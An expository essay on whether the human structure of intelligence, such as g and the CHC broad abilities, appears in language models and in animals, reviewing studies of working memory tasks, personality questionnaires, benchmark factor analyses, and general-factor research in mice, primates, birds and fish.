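Repeating digits backwards is harder than repeating them forwards for both people and models. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 language models with people on 13 psychological tasks. The models averaged 75% when repeating lists of nine digits forwards, compared with 33% for people. But they could reverse a list of three digits only 61% of the time, compared with 96% for people. A psychologist would assume, without checking, that a person who could repeat nine digits forwards could also reverse three.

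AI models can also score very unevenly across an IQ test. In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) gave most of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale to ten models. Most scored at or above the 99.5th percentile for working memory, but those that could process images scored between the 0.1th and 10th percentiles for perceptual reasoning. Some models took the instructions too literally. When asked to listen to some numbers, one replied that it was a text-based assistant and couldn't hear. Newer models are much better with images, but the human norms are no better suited to them.

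### A memory test that isn't trivial

Some memory tests are difficult even with the whole text in view. In the n-back task, the test-taker sees a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter *n* places earlier. In 2-back, for example, the second T in "T, R, T" is a match. The dual n-back, which the 2025 definition includes among its working memory tasks, requires people to follow two series at once, such as spoken letters and positions on a screen.

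An earlier study concluded that GPT-3.5 had a working memory limit of about three items, much like a person's. It used the n-back task, which asks whether each letter in a sequence matches the one n places earlier. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, gave this task to GPT-3.5 and seven other models, and had them name the earlier letter before answering. The four weakest models found the right letter at most 22% of the time in 2-back and 3-back. They mostly compared each letter with the one just before it, so they seemed to have misunderstood the task. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, was right 99% of the time in 2-back and 93% in 3-back. After seeing worked examples of increasing difficulty, it found the right letter 72% of the time in 10-back.

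But misunderstanding doesn't explain all the errors. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested 15 models and confirmed that they were nearly always attempting the right task. They still got steadily worse from 1-back to 6-back, and they made a mistake that people also make. In 2-back, a typical model wrongly reported a match for 79% of letters that matched a position next to the correct one, but for only 4% of other non-matching letters.

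Gong then examined the models' internal workings and found that when a model missed a real match, the parts that contributed most to its answers had usually attended to the correct letter, but information about nearby letters had interfered. When Gong partly erased the identities of those other letters inside the models, performance improved in 42 of 43 comparisons. Some psychologists also attribute the limits of human working memory to interference, so the n-back may measure something similar in people and in these models.

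The models were small and had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. In *CogBattery*, only the three models that could reason before answering were better than people at telling real matches from these near misses. Still, Gong's results are a reason not to dismiss a human test just because it looks easy for a machine. We can learn little about a language model's working memory from forward digit span, but we might learn something from the n-back.

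### Do the human factors hold in language models?

Researchers have also checked whether the factors behind human answers appear in language models' answers. They have mostly used personality questionnaires, which are easy to give to a chatbot. For one of the most detailed studies, *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave two questionnaires to 365 people in the UK and collected about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models.

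One questionnaire has 60 statements meant to measure six traits. The human answers produced roughly the expected factors, plus one extra. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer every time to some of the statements, so its answers were no use for factor analysis, which needs answers that vary. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the largest factor consisted almost entirely of statements that psychologists score in reverse, such as "I feel that I am an unpopular person" for extraversion. The models' answers varied with the wording of the statements, but not much with the traits.

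The average scores did not reveal this problem. On the second questionnaire, which measures darker traits, GPT-3.5 scored higher than people for sadistic cruelty. But honesty and psychopathy correlated positively in its answers (0.41) and negatively in people's (−0.57).

*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, reports figures that suggest a reason. People who agree with a statement usually disagree with its opposite, so the correlations between their scores on normal and reversed statements ranged from −0.69 to −0.82. In language models, the correlations ranged from 0.61 to 0.81 because the models tended to agree with both. Biases of this kind accounted for 81 to 90% of the variance in the models' answers and 9 to 16% of the variance in people's.

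Sühr and colleagues found a similar failure for one statement, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people but 0.25 in 100 sets of answers from GPT-4. Open-mindedness therefore accounted for 36% of the variance in the people's answers to the statement and 6% in the model's.

These studies are good evidence against taking a chatbot's personality score at face value, but they have two limitations as evidence about intelligence tests. Intelligence tests have right answers, unlike questionnaires in which people describe their own personalities, so agreeing with everything won't raise a score. The studies also compare differences between hundreds of people with differences between repeated answers from one model. If a psychologist gave the same person a questionnaire 400 times, the answers might not show the usual human factors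 either. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave open whether a model is more like a population or an individual.

The results also depend on how researchers ask the questions. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), models answered a personality questionnaire while imitating particular people. In many conditions, the questionnaire's statements fell under the same five factors as in the human data. This meets only the first stage of measurement invariance, and it may show only that the models are good at imitating how people differ.

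Measures of people can also fail checks for measurement invariance. *GYROval* notes that a well-known index of human values fails across countries, and that its creator rejects the strict version of the requirement. But the differences between countries that cause those disputes are much smaller than a change in correlation from −0.7 to 0.7.

*CogBattery* offers better evidence about mental abilities, because it used tasks with right answers and compared different models with one another. Digit span and the n-back are both working memory tasks, and their scores correlated at 0.32 across people but only 0.08 across the models. Hou and colleagues also sorted the 13 tasks into five human categories, such as working memory and social reasoning, to test whether a model's results on one task helped predict its results on others in the same category. The categories gave no reliable advantage, and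 about 15% of random groupings did at least as well. These results are a reason to doubt that human categories carry over to language models, but they are inconclusive because the study didn't include the strongest commercial models and the human data came from several samples.

### Could any set of tests be enough?

Sanghi's program failed as soon as the type of question changed. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that would never fail in this way. Its programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far, and replies with the next line. Its answers are as sensible as its programmers could make them, but Block thought the machine had no more intelligence than a toaster, because it only looks them up.

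The same trick would work for any finite set of tests, since the programmers could list every possible question with its answer. A perfect score on any number of tests therefore can't logically guarantee that a system is intelligent. A defender of the CHC model could reply that Block's machine gives the right answers but lacks the abilities, since it never reasons and so has no fluid reasoning. That reply may defend the list of abilities, but it doesn't defend the AGI Score, because graders calculate the score from the answers.

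Nobody could build Block's machine, though. If there were only ten sensible choices for each word, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ sensible conversations of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. So a real system that passes a long and unpredictable test must be using some method more compact than looking up every answer.

A compact method needn't be intelligent. There are 10⁵⁰ possible lists of 50 digits, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth, so no computer could store them all, but a one-line program can repeat any of them. Similarly, a system with a trick for a whole type of question, as Sanghi's program had for number sequences, can answer new questions of that type. Using fresh questions, the most common suggestion for making tests harder to cheat, therefore catches a system that has memorised old answers but not one with such a trick. To catch both, testers have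 to change the type of question as well.

Some systems have learned from enormous amounts of text, including many tests, so their high scores may reflect expertise more than intelligence. *Defining Intelligence*, a paper comparing how psychologists and computer scientists use the word "intelligence", concludes that the evidence supports "artificial achievement and expertise" more than artificial intelligence. Unfamiliar types of question are the obvious way to tell expertise from intelligence, because expertise helps less with them.

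Another defence is to test many abilities at once. Suppose a system without general intelligence has a one-in-five chance of having a trick for any particular ability. If the chances were independent, it would have tricks for all of ten tested abilities about one time in ten million. Bringsjord and Schimanski, in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, were so confident in testing that they proposed defining the field of AI as the attempt to build systems that score well on tests. They expected readers to find this absurdly narrow, and replied that some intelligence tests are much richer than most people think.

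The chances aren't really independent, because developers can read the list of abilities and work on each one. But breadth still makes cheating much harder. Sanghi's program would have scored very little on the 2025 definition, which includes essays, films and two-day memory tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's worry about CAPTCHAs applies only if testers choose questions because machines fail them. Testers could avoid this by choosing question types at random from a large collection before any machine has tried them.

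A system that scored 100% under those conditions would be very unlike Sanghi's program, and its score would be strong evidence of broad ability. But the testers couldn't assume that it would be good at everything a person with the same score is good at.

### From test scores to paid work

Employers use ability tests because people's scores help predict how well they will do a job. For an AI system, it is safer to test it on the work itself. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, does this with freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, in fields such as architecture and video animation. An AI agent's score is the share of projects in which evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the human professional's.

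In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5% on the benchmark of real work, while Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics, reading and writing. This contrast strongly supported critics of human tests. In November 2026, however, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, which gives anyone who took the 2.5% as proof that language models could pass tests but not do real work reason to reconsider.

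Some of the gap remains. Anthropic also announced a score of about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Its high math score was still a poor guide to how many of the projects it could complete.

Whether high scores on human tests show general intelligence depends on the definition of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* considers the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it finds that this performance would qualify them as AGI only under definitions based on task performance. Economic definitions would also require evidence that AI was replacing human labour. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to providing that evidence than an IQ test does, but an AI system can complete a project in an experiment without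 replacing the person who used to do it.

The index compares each piece of work with that of a professional in the field, and very few people are both architects and animators. Most well-educated adults would fail nearly all of the projects, so the index doesn't test whether someone has general intelligence either. A score of 41.3% doesn't mean that a system is 41.3% of the way to matching a well-educated adult.

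## Do the same factors appear in other animals?

Researchers were looking for a general factor in rats, mice and chicks by the 1930s. If other animals turned out to have the same factors as people, the human list of abilities would be a better guide to minds in general.

A general factor could appear within a species, if individuals that do well on one task also tend to do well on others, or between species, if species that do well on one measure also tend to do well on others. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, call the first g and the second G.

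Scores on two tasks can rise together across species without doing so within each species, and vice versa. Suppose three lemurs score 1 and 3, 2 and 2, and 3 and 1 on two tasks, while three chimpanzees score 7 and 9, 8 and 8, and 9 and 7. The chimpanzees have a higher average on both tasks, but within each species, the animals that do better on one task do worse on the other.

### Mice that learn everything quickly

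The best evidence for a general factor within a species comes from mice. In 2003, Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five tasks, including learning to fear a signal, telling odours apart and finding the way through a maze. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior*, a later account by the same group, explains that each task made different sensory and motor demands. The researchers also chose a genetically varied strain so that the mice would differ. Scores on all the tasks correlated positively, and a single factor accounted for 38% of the variance.

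Later experiments helped rule out some other explanations for the general factor. According to Burkart and colleagues, the factor in another 43 mice didn't depend on how active or frightened they were, or on their balance and swimming speed. Mice with high scores on the factor also tended to have better working memory and attention. They were better at working out what an unfamiliar item meant by eliminating the alternatives, a simple form of reasoning.

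The 38% is close to the figure of about 40% that Burkart and colleagues give for people, but the two aren't really comparable, because the percentage depends on the number of tasks. Most animal studies use principal component analysis. If there are *n* tasks and every pair correlates at *r*, this method gives the first factor a share of

(1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*

With five unrelated tasks, the first principal component would still explain 20% of the variance, and a correlation of only 0.225 between tasks would raise that to 38%. In a battery of 12 tasks, the same correlation would give 29%.

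Here are some other results that Burkart and colleagues collected, with the share that unrelated tasks would give. Chance raises that share in small samples.

| Animals | Number tested | Tasks | First factor | If tasks were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 56 | 5 | 38% | 20% |
| Rhesus macaques | 30 | 6 | 48% | 17% |
| Bowerbirds, one study | 21 | 6 | 27.5% | 17% |
| New Zealand robins | 16 | 6 | 34% | 17% |
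| Bowerbirds, another study | 11 | 6 | 44% | 17% |

*Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits*, a study of pheasants, shows how little such a percentage can mean. The first component accounted for 35% of the variation in four tasks, almost as much as in the mice. Yet the six correlations between the tasks ranged from −0.17 to 0.24 and averaged 0.03, and one task loaded in the opposite direction from the rest.

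### An average correlation of 0.185

Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) warn in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* that factor analysis and similar methods can give spurious results when researchers misapply them. Looking at the correlations themselves is safer. The researchers pooled 555 correlations and found an average of 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. The average is probably above zero, but a correlation this low means that an animal's score on one task accounts for about 3% of the variance in its score on another. They describe this as relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

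Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf (2023), in *Do Cleaner Fish (Labroides dimidiatus) Have General Cognitive Ability?*, reply that unreliable tests make correlations look weaker than they are. Spearman had to allow for the same problem with his Latin and French exercises. If a second round of each task correlated with the first at only 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.185 would correspond to a true one of 0.185 / √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.37. This is a fair point, since one session with a distracted animal is a noisy measurement, but the size of the correction depends on how unreliable the tests are.

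Their own example is less convincing. An earlier study had found no general factor in cleaner fish, whose scores on different tasks had an average correlation of about zero. Woodley of Menie and colleagues averaged each fish's ranks on four tasks, then correlated each task with that average. All four correlations were positive, and the average accounted for 19.3% of the variance. But each task makes up a quarter of the average, so even four unrelated tasks would each correlate with it at 0.5, and it would account for 0.5², or 25%, of the variance. The 19.3% found in the fish is lower than that, so the reanalysis gives no reason to think they have a general factor.

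*Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2024) reports a general factor that accounts for 47% of the variance in one group of about 29 bees and 52% in another of about 21. But the bees did only three tasks, which is too few to test whether a single factor fits, and Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues call independent replication crucial. They give a figure of 46% for people, slightly lower than for either group of bees, so the size of the factor is not a good measure of how much general intelligence a species has.

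Other studies have found no general factor. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* reports no significant correlation between any of the tasks in 63 mice. Kassai, Ernyey and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of general learning ability factor in a rat test battery*, found no general factor in rats across tasks from a wide range of mental domains. Older rat studies seem to give much stronger evidence for one, but many early animal studies used mainly mazes, so rats that did well across tasks may just have been good at finding their way.

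### Chimpanzees and two-year-olds

To find out whether the broad human abilities recur in animals, researchers need to give people and animals the same tasks. Herrmann, Hernandez-Lloreda and colleagues (2010), in *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities of Children*, gave 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children 15 tasks from the Primate Cognition Test Battery, which *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* describes in more detail. Some tasks involve objects, such as tracking things that move or judging quantities. Others are social, such as following a person's gaze or copying someone who shakes a reward out of a tube.

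In both chimpanzees and children, the spatial tasks formed a factor of their own. The chimpanzees had only one other factor, which mixed physical and social tasks, while the children had a separate factor for each. The battery would therefore fail even the first check for measurement invariance.

Herrmann and colleagues didn't find a general factor in either group. Since human test scores almost always produce one, its absence in the children suggests a problem with the battery rather than a difference between the species. Burkart and colleagues consider the study inconclusive about g, partly because scores on some tasks hardly varied. In 2014, Hopkins and colleagues gave 13 of the battery's tasks to another 99 chimpanzees and did find a general factor. The results held up when they retested 86 of the animals two years later. However, the factor was visible only before rotation, and seemed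 to be absent from the rotated version of the same results.

Manuel Bohn and colleagues tested 48 bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans over a year and a half for *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* (2026). Most differences between individuals were stable. The apes' scores on non-social tasks correlated well with one another, but their scores on social tasks didn't correlate with those or with each other. For example, an ape that was good at following someone's attention was no more likely to be good at understanding their signals. Bohn says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other* that the clusters expected from human studies weren't there, and that nobody has built tests specifically for the different parts of ape cognition.

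Working memory is one of the CHC broad abilities, and it doesn't clearly appear as a separate factor in chimpanzees either. In *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees*, 185 children and 55 chimpanzees did three tasks for each of working memory, inhibition (holding back a response) and shifting attention. The chimpanzees' results on tasks for different functions correlated as strongly as those on tasks for the same function, and it was unclear whether one, two or three factors fitted best. The same was true of the children, so the tasks may be too crude to separate distinct abilities.

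In *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) gave 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, a South American monkey. Burkart and colleagues report that this study found a general factor but no narrower ones. A study of 68 border collies found g and, below it, three narrower factors for navigation speed, choice speed and choice accuracy. None of the three is a CHC broad ability. In mice, researchers added more spatial tasks to Matzel's battery and found a spatial factor as well as the general one.

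### Species that do well on everything

The correlations between measures are much stronger when whole species are compared. Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) compared 62 primate species on five measures drawn from published reports: how often the animals invented new behaviour, learned from one another, used tools, extracted hidden food and deceived each other. One factor accounted for 65% of the variance. By the formula above, that means an average correlation of about 0.56, three times the average that Poirier and colleagues found.

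A 2006 analysis by Deaner and colleagues also found a general factor in different evidence, the results of nine kinds of laboratory test given to 24 groups of primates. Great apes performed best. Burkart and colleagues report that the two general factors correlate with each other and with brain size. This agreement is more impressive than either percentage, because laboratory results and records of what animals do unprompted could easily have disagreed.

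The difference between 0.56 and 0.185 comes partly from averaging many observations of a species, which removes noise, and partly from comparing animals as different as lemurs and gorillas, since a wider range of ability makes correlations stronger. *A Modular Mind?* compared individual animals from seven species of apes and monkeys and didn't support a general factor. Burkart and colleagues suggest that when species are close in general ability, their specialities can hide a general factor. For example, chimpanzees and orangutans are keener than gorillas to get food out of awkward places, which gives them an advantage on only some tasks.

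A general factor found by comparing species also doesn't prove that any animal has a general ability, because some species might just have accumulated more specialised skills than others. Burkart and colleagues think this unlikely, because each species would then have its own mixture of skills, and specialised skills need so little brain tissue that the number a species has shouldn't depend much on its brain size. They conclude that the evidence from mice and primates fits general intelligence better than a mind made only of separate specialised parts, but that the general factor in primates needs much more checking.

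Their review attracted more than two dozen commentaries. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction and can't show how an animal's mind works or evolved. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make a similar point in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, and question whether anyone should rank species by cognitive ability. *Coexistence of general intelligence and specialized modules* (2017) is more supportive and agrees that animals can have both.

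The critics are right that correlations between tasks don't reveal their cause, just as a positive manifold doesn't in people. But the evidence in mice goes beyond correlations between learning tasks, since the general factor also predicts reasoning, and training working memory raises it. Nobody has done comparable training experiments with primates.

### Hungry monkeys and bored parrots

Researchers can't tell an animal to do its best, so differences in motivation can look like differences in intelligence. Female marmosets and tamarins have beaten males at solving problems, but the females are more interested in food, while the males spend more time watching for danger. When researchers accounted for whether the animals were paying attention, the males did just as well. If some animals are hungrier than others in every test, appetite alone could produce a general factor.

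The design of a task also affects how well animals perform. Many memory tests have two options, so an animal that guesses gets a reward half the time, and Burkart and colleagues report that many monkeys are content with that. The monkeys try harder to remember when there are more places to choose from.

Tasks that suit one species may not suit another. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that when researchers gave the primate battery to 37 parrots of four species, the parrots often did no better than chance, although the same species had done well in earlier studies. They did about as well as chimpanzees on the social tasks and worse on the physical ones. The earlier successes suggest that the battery failed to detect some of the parrots' abilities.

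Differences in experience can hide a general factor, just as differences in motivation can create one. For example, only chimpanzees from communities that use tools see a stick as a possible tool. If each animal has practised different skills, its scores may be uneven even if it learned all of them through the same general ability.

Most studies also have too few animals to settle the matter. A correlation of 0.185 reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance only with about 113 or more animals, and several of the studies above had fewer than 30. Psychologists needed data from thousands of people before they could agree even roughly on the human factors.

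### What carries over from humans

A general factor is the part of the human structure that recurs most often in other animals, though it is usually weak. There is good evidence for it in mice, some in primates and birds, and very little in fish or bees. The broad abilities recur much less often. Reading and vocabulary can't be tested in mice, and the social and working memory tasks didn't form the expected groups in apes.

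Spatial ability is the best candidate for a broad ability that we share with other animals, since it formed a separate factor in children, chimpanzees and mice. But running through a maze, as a mouse does, is quite different from imagining how a folded sheet of paper will look when opened, as a person does. A species can also have one highly developed ability without being unusually clever in other ways, as with some birds that have an excellent memory for where they stored food.

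If the human broad abilities are an unreliable guide to chimpanzees, we shouldn't expect them to describe how abilities group together in minds much less like ours. A weak general factor is a safer prediction for other animals, because illness or a harmful mutation can damage an animal's whole nervous system and make it worse at many tasks at once. A mind without that biology might have a general factor for some other reason, or might not have one. Finding a general factor wouldn't show how much the mind could do. The evidence for one is stronger in mice than in chimpanzees, even though chimpanzees can solve many more kinds of problem.

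## Do the same factors appear when AI systems are tested?

Researchers can rarely test more than a hundred apes, but they can look up the scores of thousands of AI models. Developers report benchmark results for nearly every model they release. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method. In a factor analysis, the models take the place of people and the benchmarks that of tests.

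The calculations are the same as for people, but the sample is very different. Companies design each new model to beat the last one, often on the same benchmarks used in the analysis, and often build it by adjusting an existing model.

### One factor or three?

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The correlations between tasks averaged 0.56, and three factors accounted for 82% of the variance. They named the factors comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Language modelling, the skill of predicting the next word in a text, isn't one of the CHC broad abilities.

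The three factors fitted the scores poorly, which Burnell and colleagues expected with only 29 models. A second method, better suited to small samples, gave much the same factors. But two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored above 3 on the reasoning factor, while no other model scored much above 1. Those two models account for about 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores, so the factor mostly separates them from the other 27.

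Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used far more models. They started with 3,862 from a public leaderboard and kept 591 after removing near-copies. All 66 correlations between their 12 tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. For people, they give an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 and a general factor that accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance.

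Part of this difference comes from the tests, because a benchmark with hundreds of questions gives a much steadier score than a short test taken by a tired person. Ilić and Gignac estimate the human tests' reliability at perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Correcting for that much noise, as Spearman did with his Latin and French exercises, would raise the human average to about 0.6 but hardly change the models' average. Ilić and Gignac also dropped some questions that didn't correlate positively with the rest of their test, so Shalizi's complaint about how psychologists choose tests applies here in a mild form.

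The researchers expected to find four CHC broad abilities below the general factor: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and field-specific knowledge. The statistical model with those four gave impossible results, including negative variances. They found only one narrower factor, which combined field-specific knowledge with reading and writing.

The problem with fluid reasoning was that the three tests Ilić and Gignac used for it correlated less strongly than they should have if they all measured the same broad ability. Two tested mathematics, and the third, HellaSwag, asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene. HellaSwag correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the mathematics tests, but at 0.79 to 0.95 with the three reading tests.

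But the problem may be how the researchers sorted the tests. Burnell and colleagues classed HellaSwag as a test of knowledge. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) groups it with WinoGrande, one of Ilić and Gignac's reading tests, under a factor labelled "procedural commonsense". It is also unsurprising that knowledge and reading merged, because the two correlated at 0.91 in a study of 6,701 schoolchildren that Ilić and Gignac cite.

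### Achievement or intelligence?

Ilić and Gignac called their general factor "artificial general ability" because they weren't sure it was intelligence. Gignac had already argued in *Defining Intelligence* that AI models' test scores reflect achievement, because their training data may have included similar questions. Ilić and Gignac add that models often fail to apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases. They lean towards calling the factor achievement rather than intelligence, but leave the question open.

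The general factor can't show whether the systems differ in intelligence or in achievement. Pupils who have spent more years at school tend to do better in every subject, so differences in achievement can produce positive correlations among all the tests, just as differences in intelligence can. Completely new types of task would have provided better evidence, but none of the 12 tests was designed to present them.

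### Mixing old models with new ones

A general factor can also appear simply because a study includes both old and new models. Suppose it includes equal numbers of each. On every benchmark, each model scores 5 points above or below its own group's average, and scores on different benchmarks are uncorrelated within each group. The table shows the results when the two groups are analysed together.

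| Lead of new models over old | Correlation between any two benchmarks | First component, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 20% |
| 10 points | 25/50 = 0.50 | 60% |
| 20 points | 100/125 = 0.80 | 84% |
| 30 points | 225/250 = 0.90 | 92% |

The numerator of each fraction is the variance between the groups, which is the square of half the lead. The denominator is that variance plus the variance within each group, 25. With a lead of 30 points, the first component looks much stronger than g does in people, even though we couldn't use a model's mathematics score to predict how its coding compares with that of other models of the same age.

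The research group Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own data, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. The real gaps can be larger than those in the table. Krakauer (2026) estimates in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that scores rose by 9 percentage points a year on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 34 on MATH, a set of competition problems.

Krakauer tried to separate this effect from any real general factor. The study covers 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but only 42% of the score table is filled in, because developers stop reporting old benchmarks and early models were never tested on new ones. Only 19 models had scores on all five main benchmarks: MMLU, MATH, GSM8K (school arithmetic word problems), HumanEval (writing code) and GPQA Diamond (very hard science questions). The first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

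Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line, which measures how good the model was for its release date. The first component's share of the variance fell to 77%, with an average correlation of 0.71. Release dates explain some of the general factor, but apparently not most of it. The 77% may still be too high, because progress on some benchmarks was slowing as scores approached 100%, and a straight line doesn't completely remove a curved trend.

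### Did the general factor fall?

Another way to limit the effect of time is to compare only models from the same period. Krakauer did this with four benchmarks, leaving out GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

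Krakauer explains the fall from 92% to 64% by saying that companies stopped developing models in the same way. In 2023 they mostly made models bigger, which improved everything at once. Later they began to specialise, and some models, such as OpenAI's o1, worked through a problem step by step before answering.

The last row gives little support to this account because it contains only four models. Even if four models had random scores on four benchmarks, the first component would account for about 63% of the variance on average. The 64% is therefore no evidence of a general factor among the latest models, but four models are also too few to rule one out. Krakauer treats the result as a description that needs more data.

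The fall from 92% to 80% is based on eight and seven models respectively, which is better but still very few. It may also simply reflect the best models approaching full marks, which leaves their scores less room to differ. A narrower range of scores usually shrinks correlations, as it did for Guilford's university students.

When Krakauer added the models one at a time in order of release, without removing the old ones, the first component stayed above 90% throughout. The weak early models kept it high, much as in the example of old and new models.

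### Looking for abilities below the general factor

The CHC model also requires narrower groups of tests whose scores correlate for reasons other than g. To look for them, Krakauer removed the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks and correlated what was left. MATH and GPQA Diamond were still correlated (0.59), as were GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53). Krakauer calls the first pair a reasoning cluster and the second an execution cluster. Correlations between the clusters were as low as −0.80.

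The negative correlations are largely a product of the method, though Krakauer interprets them as trade-offs, in which models get better at one thing at the expense of another. All five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, so once that component is removed, a model that scores higher than expected on some benchmarks has to score lower than expected on others. With five benchmarks, the average correlation then has to be about −1/4, and Krakauer's was −0.24.

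The two pairs are more informative, because nothing in the method requires those benchmarks to go together. But they don't match the CHC broad abilities. GSM8K and MATH both test mathematics, yet they fall in different clusters, and MATH is grouped with GPQA Diamond, a science test. The clusters also aren't very stable. After removing the general component, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond dropped from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third. Krakauer also compared the real data with randomly shuffled scores, and no second component was larger than chance could explain.

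Larger collections of benchmarks show a similar pattern. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The difference should be larger if the categories corresponded to separate abilities.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the general component accounted for about half the variance, and a second component was barely larger than expected by chance. Models that scored high on the second component were good at working as agents, for example by operating a computer, but bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so the author named the component "Claudiness". It probably reflects what Anthropic chose to work on rather than anything psychologists would list as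 a mental ability.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, had the largest sample, with more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks. They compared six possible structures and preferred one with a general factor plus a separate, uncorrelated factor for each benchmark. A CHC-style hierarchy, with a general factor above the others, fitted almost as well. But the lower factors in both were just the six benchmarks, so the comparison didn't test whether the CHC list of abilities is right. The evidence for even those factors was weak, because the more flexible structures could still fit well when the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random.

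Hardy and colleagues also found signs that models' scores reflected how companies had trained them. Models tuned to follow instructions scored much higher on the instruction-following factor and tended to score lower on the factor for MuSR, a test of looser, less formal reasoning. Burnell and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that instruction tuning was associated with better reasoning but worse language modelling. Education shapes people's abilities too, but training can change a model's strengths far more quickly.

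### Why would a model be good at everything?

In people, the rival explanations of the positive manifold concern how the mind works, such as a single general ability or many abilities that help one another grow. In AI models, another possible explanation is size, usually measured by the number of parameters, the adjustable values a model learns in training. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor in earlier studies mostly reflected model size. When Kearns included size in the statistical model as a cause of the AI models' abilities, the dominant factor disappeared and the fit improved. Hardy and colleagues also found that their general factor rose very consistently with size.

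Size doesn't explain everything in Ilić and Gignac's data, however. Its correlation with their general factor was 0.54, and the average loading of a test on that factor was 0.81. Size would therefore account for about (0.81 × 0.54)², or 19%, of the variance in a typical test. Removing its effect from an average correlation of 0.73 leaves

(0.73 − 0.19) / (1 − 0.19) = 0.67

The positive correlations among test scores would remain almost unchanged. A better measure of scale than model size might explain more of them, because the amount of training data also matters and a small recent model can outperform a large old one.

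Even if scale explained the whole factor, the general ability could still be real, contrary to what Kearns suggests. Older children do better than younger ones on almost every test, and their greater ability is real even though it comes with age. Scale would explain why some models are more capable than others, but that would be a poor reason to think that they have anything like human g.

Shared training data is another possible cause. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which cover law, history and programming, so a model that learns more from the text may improve at all three. Some developers may also have let benchmark questions into their training data, which would raise scores on several benchmarks without making the model better at anything else.

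The remaining explanation is that companies work on everything at once. Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" case: mathematics, coding and vision are unrelated and each needs its own work, but customers want all of them, so companies with enough money and staff improve them all. In the alternative, "deep" case, one underlying ability affects performance on all kinds of tasks, and the only way to improve a model is to raise that ability. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases.

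Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent case, since Anthropic's work on coding agents didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. That seems right, but there could still be a good deal of transfer between tasks. A more convincing test would be for a company to train a model on only one skill and see whether it improved at the others, which is much easier to do with a model than with a child. Factor analysis can't replace that experiment because it is only applied to finished models.

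### A general factor without the CHC abilities

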